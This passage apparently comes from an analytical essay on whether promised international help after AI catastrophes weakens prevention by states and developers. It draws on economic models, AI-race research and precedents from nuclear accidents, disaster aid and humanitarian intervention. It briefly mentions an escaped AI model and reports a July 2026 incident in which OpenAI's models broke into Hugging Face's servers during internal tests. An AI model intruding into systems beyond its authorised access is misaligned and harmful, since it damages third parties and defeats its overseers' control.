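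Some governments have been reluctant to accept foreign help after a disaster. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge that it needed international assistance with Chernobyl until 1990, four years after the accident, according to the United Nations' *The persistent legacy of the Chernobyl disaster*. When the submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000, Russia took four days to accept British and Norwegian offers of help. All 118 men aboard died, although at least 23 had survived the initial explosions, probably only for hours. After Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in May 2008, the military government accepted some supplies but kept most foreign aid workers out for about three weeks.

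To get help from foreign engineers, a state with an escaped AI model might have to show them the model and the networks it had entered, perhaps including military ones. A government that would never agree to this would gain nothing from an offer of help, so the offer could not make it less careful to prevent an escape.

However, the refusals are weaker evidence than they look. Leaders who turn help away while their own citizens are dying may not have spent much on prevention in the first place. Other governments do accept help. Japan's foreign ministry lists 128 countries, regions and organisations that sent relief goods or donations in 2011. A secretive government could also refuse the engineers but accept the money.

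### Does a larger loss make moral hazard smaller?

Moral hazard stays small when help covers only a small share of a state's loss. A larger loss makes a government more careful, but covering half of that loss still doubles the chance of an incident. A large loss makes the covered share small only if help does not grow with the loss.

Whether foreigners gain from the extra care depends on how much their own losses grow. Suppose the source state's own loss were $5 trillion, ten times the base case. If damage abroad stayed at $500 billion, cover for half the source state's loss would add $0.2 billion a year to expected harm abroad, a tenth of what it adds in the base case. If damage abroad also grew tenfold, the same cover would add $2.0 billion a year, as it does in the base case.

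The evidence from Chernobyl and Fukushima has a related weakness because no treaty guaranteed help to either source state. The convention on nuclear assistance came after Chernobyl and lets members decline. The tiny shares of losses that outside help covered therefore reflect voluntary aid, and a treaty with guaranteed payments would be designed to raise them. They are better evidence about a modest treaty, since tripling the help that Ukraine received would still bring the covered share to only about 4%.

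### When a state has nothing more to lose

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might do. A firm worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so a potential $10 billion damages award deters it no more than a $1 billion one. Trout proposes government insurance to address this problem among AI developers, but adds in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival.

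In the model, D cannot exceed the total the government has to lose. If that total is $10 trillion, the government spends $12.4 billion a year and accepts a 0.02% yearly chance of catastrophe, whether the catastrophe would ruin one country or kill everyone on Earth. If the rest of the world had another $190 trillion at stake, the best budget for everyone together would be $18.4 billion a year, which would lower the yearly chance to 0.001%.

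The same limit on a state's losses can also reduce the effect of promised help on prevention. Consider a state with $10 trillion to lose and an incident that leaves it with $15 trillion of damage and foreign claims. Help worth $3 trillion would still leave it with nothing, so the promise gives it no reason to spend less on prevention. Help worth $8 trillion would let it keep $3 trillion, which is 30% cover for its own $10 trillion loss, even though the help pays more than half the total bill.

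An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to give or receive help. The covered share is therefore zero, so a promise of help could not by itself lead a government to risk one. The government would still do too little to prevent one, because it would be ignoring most of what was at stake, but withdrawing the promise would not make it do more.

That conclusion holds only if governments take separate precautions against existential and survivable incidents. But testing models before release and protecting them from theft can help against both. Suppose that one in every hundred incidents in the base case grew into a catastrophe that cost the state $10 trillion and left nobody able to help. Without a promise of help, the state's average loss per incident would be $595 billion, and the yearly chance of an incident would be 0.34%. A promise to cover half the loss from the other ninety-nine would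 lower the average to $347.5 billion and raise the chance to 0.58%. This 71% rise is smaller than the doubling in the base case because the state would still fear the uncovered catastrophe. But the chance of that catastrophe would also rise by 71%, even though the promise doesn't apply to it.

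## What if those who decide on safety do not bear the losses?

The prospect of heavy losses makes a country more careful about AI safety only if the people who set its policy would feel those losses. A few politicians set the safety budget and company executives decide when to train and release a model, but the citizens who would die or lose their savings in an AI catastrophe do not make these decisions. If the decision-makers would bear only a small part of the damage, they will take too little care even when nobody has promised help. A promise of help may also be small compared with the national loss but large compared with their share of it.

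### Do voters reward prevention?

An elected leader has a personal reason to prevent disasters if voters reward prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tests whether voters in the United States do so. It compares county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending and disaster damage in the three years before each vote. It separates spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. It then measures whether the president's party gained votes in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

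Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the incumbent president's party for disaster relief. An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Federal spending was in line with these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

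Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within a single presidential term, which suggests that their indifference is not just due to benefits arriving after a president has left office. Among relief programmes, they rewarded only those that paid individuals directly, not grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris, so they seem to have responded to money they received themselves.

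The $15 figure also gives a rough idea of how heavily leaders discount a disaster. A government that counts the whole national loss spends until the last dollar prevents one dollar of damage. A leader who counts only a fraction w of the loss stops when the last dollar still prevents 1/w dollars of damage. If that neglect were the only reason for underspending, a return of $15 would imply that leaders count about 7% of the loss. But $15 is an average, and Healy and Malhotra caution that the best unfunded project would return somewhat less, which implies a larger fraction. For an illustration, 10% is a reasonable assumption.

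A tenth could still be too low for AI. Voters don't blame a president when a hurricane forms, but they might well blame a leader whose regulators had let a dangerous model escape. A leader who feared being pressured to resign, as Naoto Kan was after Fukushima, would take far more than a tenth of the loss into account.

### A leader who counts a tenth of the loss

Even without any promise of help, a leader in the base case who counts only 10% of the $500 billion national loss sets the safety budget as if $50 billion were at stake. Spending on prevention falls from $6.44 billion to $1.83 billion a year, the yearly chance of an incident rises from 0.4% to 4%, and expected outside harm rises from $2.0 billion to $20 billion a year.

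Suppose other states promise $10 billion in help. The promise's effect depends on how much of that help the leader counts. If the leader counts all of it, the loss the leader considers falls from $50 billion to $40 billion, and the chance of an incident rises to 5%. If the leader discounts the help as heavily as the damage, the $10 billion counts as $1 billion, and the chance rises to 4.08%.

| Share of the loss the leader counts | Promised help | Spending on prevention ($bn a year) | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected outside harm ($bn a year) |
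|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 6.44 | 0.40% | 2.0 |
| 100% | $10bn, counted in full | 6.40 | 0.41% | 2.0 |
| 10% | None | 1.83 | 4.00% | 20.0 |
| 10% | $10bn, counted at 10% | 1.79 | 4.08% | 20.4 |
| 10% | $10bn, counted in full | 1.39 | 5.00% | 25.0 |

More generally, if the leader counts a fraction w of the loss and a fraction v of the help, a covered share a multiplies the chance of an incident by

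1/(1 − (v/w)a).

When v and w are equal, this is the original formula. When the leader counts all of the help but only a tenth of the loss, a covered share of 2% has the same effect as 20% in the original formula. This leader would also stop all spending on prevention once help reached $30 billion, rather than $480 billion (96% of the loss).

The low covered shares after past nuclear accidents are less reassuring under this assumption, though they do not imply that prevention would collapse. If the shares are multiplied by ten, the 0.7% for Belarus and Ukraine together would raise the chance of an incident by 7.5%, and Ukraine's own 1.3% would raise it by 15%.

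Whether a leader would count help more heavily than damage depends on why the leader neglects the damage. A president who expects to leave office before an incident does not expect to receive the help either. A president who thinks an incident very unlikely also expects little help, because help arrives only if one occurs. Both discount help and damage together, which gives the 4.08% figure. Help counts for more only if the leader can profit from it personally while other people suffer the damage, for example by handing out foreign cash before an election.

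The American evidence only partly supports this possibility. Relief won votes for the president's party, but Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not significantly reward state governors for federal relief. A national leader who distributes foreign money may be in a similar position, since the money comes from someone else. Help from foreign engineers would probably win the leader even fewer votes, because American voters rewarded only direct payments. The 5% figure is therefore a pessimistic case.

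### Developers that cannot pay for a catastrophe

Companies make many safety decisions before any government sees them, and a developer may well be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. The base-case incident does $1,000 billion of damage at home and abroad. A developer worth $50 billion could pay at most 5% of that, even if courts held it liable for everything. If it set its safety budget by the same formula, it would accept a 4% yearly chance of an incident, as would the leader who counts a tenth of the national loss. A developer worth $500 billion would accept 0.4%. More valuable companies therefore have more reason to be careful, provided an incident would cost them their value.

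Customers can't be relied on to make AI companies careful enough. Trout argues that markets discipline companies least over catastrophic accidents that hurt people who aren't their customers. A company whose chatbot gives bad advice loses subscribers, but the victims of an engineered virus may never have dealt with the company whose model helped design it.

The prospect of a government bailout or subsidy further reduces what a company can lose, which Trout calls charity hazard. If hospitals, banks and ministries all depend on one developer's models, their government may have to keep the developer running after an incident, whatever caused it. Suppose the owners of the $50 billion company expect a rescue to preserve half its value. With only $25 billion at stake, the company cuts its safety spending from $1.83 billion to $0.45 billion a year and accepts an 8% chance of an incident.

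This is moral hazard created by the company's own government. A foreign promise of $10 billion would not by itself change the company's calculation, because the remaining $990 billion of damage would still ruin it. The promise could matter indirectly if foreign money for the victims left the government with more to spend on rescuing the company. The government could then fund the company's compensation payments, as Japan did for Tepco, at less cost to its own taxpayers.

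A government can also require more safety than a company would choose. In the model, the chance of an incident depends only on total spending, so a regulator who counted the whole national loss could hold a careless developer to 0.4%. The company's limited liability does the most damage when the politicians overseeing it are careless too.

Insurers might take over part of the regulator's work. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes that the law require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. An insurer with its own money at risk would have reason to inspect the developers' precautions. Trout rules out an insurer owned by a single developer, since that developer would be covering its own risk.

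### When the damage falls on someone else

An incident in July 2026 showed on a small scale how a developer's decisions can harm others. During internal tests, AI models at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's precautions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also entered parts of OpenAI's own research network and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI cloud platform. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

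OpenAI bore some costs itself. It paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI described this as a "significant cost", but did not mention any payment to Hugging Face in its account. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

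The public learned what had happened mainly from the companies. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after finishing its review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and published it about five weeks after its first disclosure. It was also unclear whether anyone had broken the law. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that hacking offences require a person to hack knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

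OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the incident is not an example of one state's developer harming another state. It was also far too small to count as a catastrophe. But a foreign victim would face the same uncertainty about liability, and its government would have to pursue the matter in another country. The losses that OpenAI accepted, however, suggest that moral hazard is weaker than this uncertainty implies, because a developer that can lose valuable time after an incident has some reason to take care even if nobody forces it to compensate the victim.

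Leaders of a source state may disregard foreign victims as well as neglect losses at home. A leader who counts a tenth of the national loss and none of the foreign loss accepts a 4% chance of an incident, 20 times the 0.2% that would be best for everyone, at home and abroad. Even on the pessimistic assumption about how leaders value help, the promise of $10 billion in help raises that chance by only a quarter.

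### Does competition matter more than any promise?

Competition can weaken prevention even when the people in charge would lose everything in a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. In Gan's main example, faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe at any one company would wipe out the stakes of all three. But a company that moves faster collects its profits sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize for leadership.

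With Gan's main figures, the three racing companies take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the same pace for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

Two forces account for the difference. The first is the contest for the prize. The second is the shared hazard, since each company gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the industry's losses from the danger it adds. Gan shows that a racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by at least

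Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning. The first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, totaling about 8.3%. If one rule bound all the companies, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay, because one of them wins the prize whatever pace they all keep.

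The contest's share of the extra danger depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company instead counts all the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the last 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, an average of 44%.

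These figures do not show how fast real companies race. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, and chooses κ to make the model reproduce that pace. The result shows how strong the contest must be if companies behave this way.

In the model, voluntary restraint would achieve little. If only one of the three companies adopted the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57%. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed. Gan finds that such an accord would not slow the race. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would race faster in response, and the chance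 of catastrophe would still be 54%.

This model includes no promise of emergency help. Withdrawing such a promise would not slow the companies, because they race for reasons unrelated to any help other states might later send. A promise would make the race worse only if it protected part of what the companies stand to lose and so weakened their reason to avoid a catastrophe.

### Can danger stop a race?

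In Gan's model, companies choose a pace once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate and determines how capable AI can safely become. If either company exceeds that limit, both risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The effective hazard measures how dangerous it is to race from the safety limit, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. If it is below

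(1 − g)(α − β),

the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above

(1 − g)α,

a race at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, which means that at least one company would gain by slowing down. Between these two values, either outcome is possible. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, as in one of the paper's examples, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

In the range between them, a race can continue even though both companies would prefer a safe pace. In that example, where the effective hazard is 0.9, a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. Each company races because it expects the other to.

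High risk restrains the companies only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if each company learns of the other's progress after a delay, a race remains possible at any level of risk. They suggest outside evaluators who could reveal a company's internal progress. They count only the companies' lost profits as losses, and note that companies that also cared about the public's losses would find it easier to keep to a safe pace. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

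Promised help could change the companies' choice in this model, but only within a narrow range of hazards. If the risk is constant above the safety limit, help that restores 2% of the companies' future profits after a disaster has the same effect as reducing the hazard by 2%. If the effective hazard were 1.01 in the example, the promise would lower it to 0.99 and make a full-speed race possible again. At a hazard of 2, help would have to restore half of the companies' profits to do the same. Help that went only to the public would not change the companies' choice.

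### An experiment on racing

People might not respond to risk as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with more than 300 participants playing in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

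Choosing unsafe development more often also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. This risk applied if the player won or tied. An offer of help would reduce it, so the experiment bears directly on moral hazard.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% removes a third of the risk, much as help might cover a third of a loss. In the base case, covering a third of the loss would raise the chance of an incident by half.

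The opponent's behaviour mattered more. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, their odds of making an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so both need confirmation in a new experiment.

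The experiment gives some reason to think that modest help would not change behaviour much during a race. It is weaker evidence about generous help, because players in the 10% group seem to have chosen unsafe development more often than the others, although the difference was not significant after the first round. The game also did not include any bystanders, and someone playing for small sums may treat a setback very differently from a minister who faces thousands of deaths.

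### Promised help during a race

The base case can include racing as an extra cost of prevention. Suppose that every dollar a government spends on safety also costs the country $9 in lost ground to its rivals. The government counts the whole national loss, but prevention is now ten times as expensive, so its best choice becomes

p* = 10/(kD).

When no help is given, racing alone leads to too little prevention, which raises the yearly chance of an incident from 0.4% to 4% and expected outside harm by $18 billion.

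During a race, a promise of $10 billion raises the chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 4.08% and adds about $0.4 billion a year to expected outside harm. This is much less than the harm added by racing itself, but ten times what the same promise would add without a race. A promise to cover half the loss would raise the chance to 8% and add $20 billion a year, compared with $2.0 billion in the original base case. Each promise raises the chance by the same percentage with or without a race, but racing makes the starting chance much higher.

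This pattern no longer holds when a leader ignores enough of the national loss. Suppose the country is racing and its leader also counts only a tenth of that loss. The first dollar of prevention would cost $10 and save $2.50 of the damage that the leader counts. The leader would spend nothing on prevention, and the chance of an incident would be 10% a year, whether or not other states had promised to help.

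## Have other rescue promises weakened prevention where local losses were heavy?

No state has yet rescued another from an AI catastrophe, so the argument about heavy losses at home has to be tested on other dangers. The most useful cases are those in which carelessness mainly hurts the careless country or group, but outsiders might still help. Storms, epidemics, civil wars and nuclear accidents fit fairly well. Climate change fits less well, but it is the only one researchers have studied with experiments.

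### Foreign aid and deaths in natural disasters

A government that expects aid after a disaster may neglect storm warnings or building codes, even though this puts its own citizens at risk. Economists call this problem the Samaritan's dilemma, a term James Buchanan introduced in 1975. *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Raschky and Schwindt, 2009) explains it with a simple game. The donor prefers to help whatever the recipient does. With aid, the recipient's payoff is 3 if it makes an effort and 4 if it makes little effort, so it makes little effort.

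That outcome depends on neglect being worth more to the recipient. If a cyclone kills thousands and aid replaces only a little of what the country lost, the 4 should be much lower and the dilemma disappears. *Foreign Aid in the Aftermath of Large Natural Disasters* (2012) examined disasters between 1970 and 2008 and found that the extra aid typically covered only 3% of the economic damage. In the base case, that share would raise the chance of an incident by about 3%. But the study also cites work on hurricanes by the economist Dean Yang that put the share at 73%, which would multiply the chance by 3.7.

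Raschky and Schwindt (2016), in *Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma*, studied 5,089 major disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. They concluded that past aid had weakened governments' incentives to protect their people, making disasters more likely and more harmful. The effect seemed stronger in poorer countries and in those with weaker political institutions.

Their 2009 version shows how much the answer varies with the type of disaster. It covers 1980 to 2002 and includes some rich countries. Raschky and Schwindt compared the deaths in each disaster with the aid per person the country had received the year before, allowing for income, population, the strength of the event and other factors. Aid might also go to countries that are vulnerable for other reasons, so the researchers made a second set of estimates using only the part of aid predicted by a country's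 oil and gas and by how often it voted with the United States at the United Nations.

| Type of disaster | Events in main estimate | Change in deaths for 1% more aid (standard error) | Same, using predicted aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms | 292 | +0.79% (0.35) | +1.27% (0.62) |
| Floods | 1,125 | +0.10% (0.25) | +0.42% (0.62) |
| Earthquakes | 367 | −0.96% (0.75) | +1.28% (1.82) |

As a rule of thumb, an estimate smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so only the results for storms are clear. Storms may stand out because protection against them is cheap. International agencies often provide the forecasts, and a government can save lives just by passing on the warning. Earthquake-resistant buildings cost so much that a poor country may have few of them with or without aid, so aid has little prevention to weaken. For floods, a further analysis found that aid made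 a country more likely to have some deaths in a given year but reduced the total number. Aid also pays for roads and telephones, which help people escape.

Even the storm result is fragile. It lost statistical significance when Raschky and Schwindt controlled for countries' colonial history, and again when they looked at each large donor's aid separately. They also used general development aid as a proxy because they had no direct measure of the relief governments expected. Their data therefore can't distinguish a government that was counting on a rescue from one that used this aid to replace its own spending on protection.

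Typical amounts of aid are also too small to explain the storm estimate under the safety budget model. In that model, a 1% increase in promised help raises the chance of an incident by a/(1 − a)%, where a is the share of the loss that the help covers. An estimate of 0.79% would fit a government that expected help to cover 44% of its loss. With 3% cover, the figure would be 0.03%. Either governments expected far more help than they usually receive, or they cared less about the losses than the model assumes, or something else links aid to deaths. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that local deaths always keep moral hazard small, but it is not a good guide to how large moral hazard would be for AI.

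### Did health aid replace governments' own spending?

Disease is another loss that falls mostly on the country where it occurs. In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) examined whether governments nevertheless spent less of their own money on health when donors gave them more. They combined records from governments, the World Health Organization and the International Monetary Fund, and filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates. They estimated that for each extra dollar of health aid a government received, it spent $0.43 to $1.14 less of its own money on health. Aid to non-governmental organisations, by contrast, increased government health spending. Developing countries' own health spending nearly doubled between 1995 and 2006, so aid to governments mostly slowed the growth of that spending rather than reducing it.

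The study drew several challenges. David Roodman, then at the Center for Global Development, suspected the reverse, that donors sent more money to governments that spent little on health. Lu and colleagues had used a statistical method intended to rule this out. In *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), Roodman explains that they used too many instruments, the variables meant to isolate the effect of aid, for the method's own validity test to be reliable. With fewer instruments, the method began to fail that test. Roodman accepted that the correlation might be real but not that it proved aid had displaced governments' own health spending.

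Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid raised another challenge, arguing that a few unusual observations drove the result, but they then found an error in their own analysis. Their *Retraction* (2012) reported that the corrected version gave an effect similar to the original. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013), Murray, Dieleman and colleagues, including two of the original researchers, defended an estimate of $0.46 per dollar (95% confidence interval $0.24 to $0.67). They admitted that the data were poor. For example, about 40% of the IMF reports needed to track tax revenue were missing or unavailable. Dieleman and Hanlon's *Measuring the Displacement and Replacement of Government Health Expenditure* (2014) studied 119 countries and estimated that displacement had reduced total government health spending by $152.8 billion between 1995 and 2010 (interval $46.9 billion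 to $277.6 billion).

More recent data suggest a smaller effect, at least at first. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, examined 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. When health aid to a government rose by 1% relative to national income, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year. At the average levels in their sample, that is about 16 cents for each dollar of aid. In their model, about 69% of any change in spending persists into the following year, so a permanent increase in aid would eventually displace about 50 cents per dollar. If so, the new estimate is lower than the old one mostly because of timing. But they found no displacement when they measured spending per person, and they warn that their result did not hold in every check.

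Both sides of the dispute now accept that some governments shift money when aid arrives. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, find it more surprising that so much aid stays in the health sector, since a government with more income would normally spread it across several needs. They think it matters more where the displaced money goes, because building a water chlorination plant is very different from buying new vehicles for the cabinet. Displacement also varied by country. They cite a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments responded to foreign money for HIV by spending more of their own.

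Health aid arrives every year whether or not anything has gone wrong, so it is more like a foreign grant for AI safety testing than like emergency help. In the base case, a government given $1 billion of prevention would cut its own spending by exactly $1 billion, because its best total budget would still be $6.44 billion. Health ministries seem to have cut their spending by less than the aid they received, but they did cut it, even though their own citizens would bear the consequences. Heavy local losses therefore do not stop a government from adjusting its budget to what foreigners will pay for.

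### Rebels who expected a rescue

Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that the possibility of massacre sometimes fails to deter rebellion, though it should be a stronger deterrent than any budget shortfall. Most groups that suffer discrimination never take up arms. In 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were in a violent rebellion of at least moderate size. When a weak group does rebel, the state may kill large numbers of its civilians. Kuperman suggests that some leaders take that risk because they expect foreign governments to intervene on humanitarian grounds.

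Kuperman tests this against other explanations in Bosnia and Kosovo. The leaders might not have believed the state's threats, might have expected violence whatever they did, might have thought they could win alone, or might not have been acting strategically at all. Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders from each group, including the later presidents, and checked their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their opponents.

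Bosnia's Muslim leaders had good reason to believe the threats. In 1991 Serb forces had seized about a third of neighbouring Croatia after it left Yugoslavia, and Bosnia had more Serbs and fewer weapons. Its leaders also had alternatives. They negotiated over staying in Yugoslavia, and in early 1992 they twice accepted and then abandoned a European plan to divide Bosnia into ethnic cantons before independence. Hasan Cengic, who secretly obtained weapons for the Muslims, told Kuperman that they knew they could not defend themselves. They planned to win international recognition first so that other countries would help when the Serbs attacked. About 100,000 people died in the war that followed. In 1995 the Muslims accepted a partition similar to the one they had rejected.

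The timing in Kosovo is also suggestive. Kosovo's Albanians suffered much worse discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims but stayed mostly peaceful for years. They began a full rebellion only in 1998, after NATO had intervened in Bosnia. According to The American Interest's *It's Fatally Flawed* (2013), the Bosnian intervention helped the Kosovo Liberation Army sideline Ibrahim Rugova, who favoured non-violent resistance. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999, and Kosovo became independent in 2008.

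Critics object that two cases in which groups did rebel cannot show how often the hope of rescue has this effect. Some add that a government can foresee intervention as well as the rebels can, so it should offer them better terms rather than fight. Kuperman replies that uncertainty can lead both sides to expect victory, and that a state may fight one group to discourage others even if it expects foreign intervention. Another objection is that moral hazard requires hidden behaviour, such as leaving a bicycle unlocked, whereas a rebellion is public, but this affects whether the term fits more than how serious the danger is.

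Intervention may also prevent atrocities. *The Road to Hell?* (Kydd and Straus, 2013) describes the opposing view, that a credible threat to intervene should deter a government from killing civilians. Critics point out that regional and civil violence rose between 1989 and 1993, but ethnic conflict then declined as intervention became more accepted. So much else changed after the Cold War that this trend is weak evidence. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* supports Kuperman's side with a theoretical model in which interventions that make war less destructive for everyone also make conflict more likely.

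Kuperman's cases are the best evidence here that terrible losses do not rule out moral hazard. But intervention offered the rebels something that emergency help for AI normally would not, which was a chance of winning. Let R be the loss that leaders expect from retaliation, V the value they place on independence, and m the extra chance of independence that a rebellion gains from foreign intervention. If they have no hope of winning alone, rebellion pays when

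mV > R.

If V is five times R, a 20% chance is enough to break even, even though foreigners repay none of the loss. But in the base case, help only reduces the damage. A promise to help after an AI incident would resemble Kuperman's cases if it also protected a prize, for example by keeping a country's leading developer in business. The leaders in Bosnia may also have given too little weight to deaths among ordinary people, much as an elected leader might neglect prevention that wins no votes. The interviews are not enough to fully distinguish undervaluing those deaths from sincerely believing that independence was worth a war.

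### Have liability caps made nuclear plants less safe?

Since 1957, the United States has limited what its nuclear industry must pay the public after an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of that year capped compensation for one accident at $560 million, of which the government would provide $500 million. Operators now have to cover compensation themselves, up to about $16 billion, and would share most of it through payments due after an accident.

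It is hard to tell whether limited liability has made American reactors less safe by making operators careless, because the law has covered the whole commercial industry from the start. Economists have instead tried to value the cap as a subsidy. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. Neither figure measures how operators behaved, and the tenfold gap between them shows how uncertain the cost of the rarest accidents is.

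The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suggests why a cap on liability might matter less than it seems. The owner lost a nearly new reactor, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million for the public's claims and related legal costs, which did not reach the cap. Japan set no limit on its operators' liability, and the Fukushima accident still happened. One accident cannot show that unlimited liability is useless, and Tepco's liability was limited in practice because it could not have paid the full bill without the state's help.

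Sales of American nuclear reactors provide better evidence on operators' incentives. From the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies, which earned money only when they had electricity to sell. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Catherine Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. Plants produced more electricity under the new owners, and safety seems to have improved. The new owners may have taken more care because they lost revenue when a fault shut a plant down. But Hausman could measure only ordinary safety problems, because major accidents are too rare for such a comparison. The liability cap also applied to both groups, so the comparison could not test its effect.

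An AI developer may have less to lose than a reactor owner. A meltdown destroys the plant where it happens, whereas an AI model that attacks hospitals abroad leaves its developer's data centres intact. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation, which would hurt the developer responsible, but its competitors would bear part of the loss. The nuclear evidence therefore supports the argument about local losses most strongly for AI incidents that would put the developer out of business.

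### Does a fallback make people less careful?

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a form of solar geoengineering. Many people worry that the mere possibility will weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions. This kind of moral hazard is easier to test for than other kinds because researchers can tell some people about geoengineering and not others.

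*Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz, 2016) reports an experiment in which more than 650 participants in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about aerosol injection offset more than the others, apparently because they saw it as a threat. People may take the existence of a drastic remedy as a sign that the danger is serious.

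How a fallback is described seems to matter. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, gave Americans different descriptions of geoengineering. People who read that it was a major solution worried less about climate change and gave less support to cutting emissions. The effect was smaller when it was described as a small part of the answer. This fits the idea that a fallback weakens prevention only if people expect it to remove much of the loss.

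Fear of moral hazard can also do damage. In an experiment by Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022), groups tried to avert a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to prevention. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to contribute less, and so tended not to use it, even though it would have left everyone better off. Governments would make a similar mistake if they overestimated moral hazard and therefore refused to promise aid for AI catastrophes.

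These experiments measure the choices of ordinary people over minutes, for small sums or none. They cannot capture years of lobbying by companies that would profit from delay, and a finance minister may be more calculating about a fallback than a member of the public is. An individual who stops cutting emissions also suffers almost none of the resulting harm, which should make moral hazard easier to find. That makes the German result more striking, but it concerns a risky technology rather than a promise of help from friendly governments.

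### Where the evidence agrees

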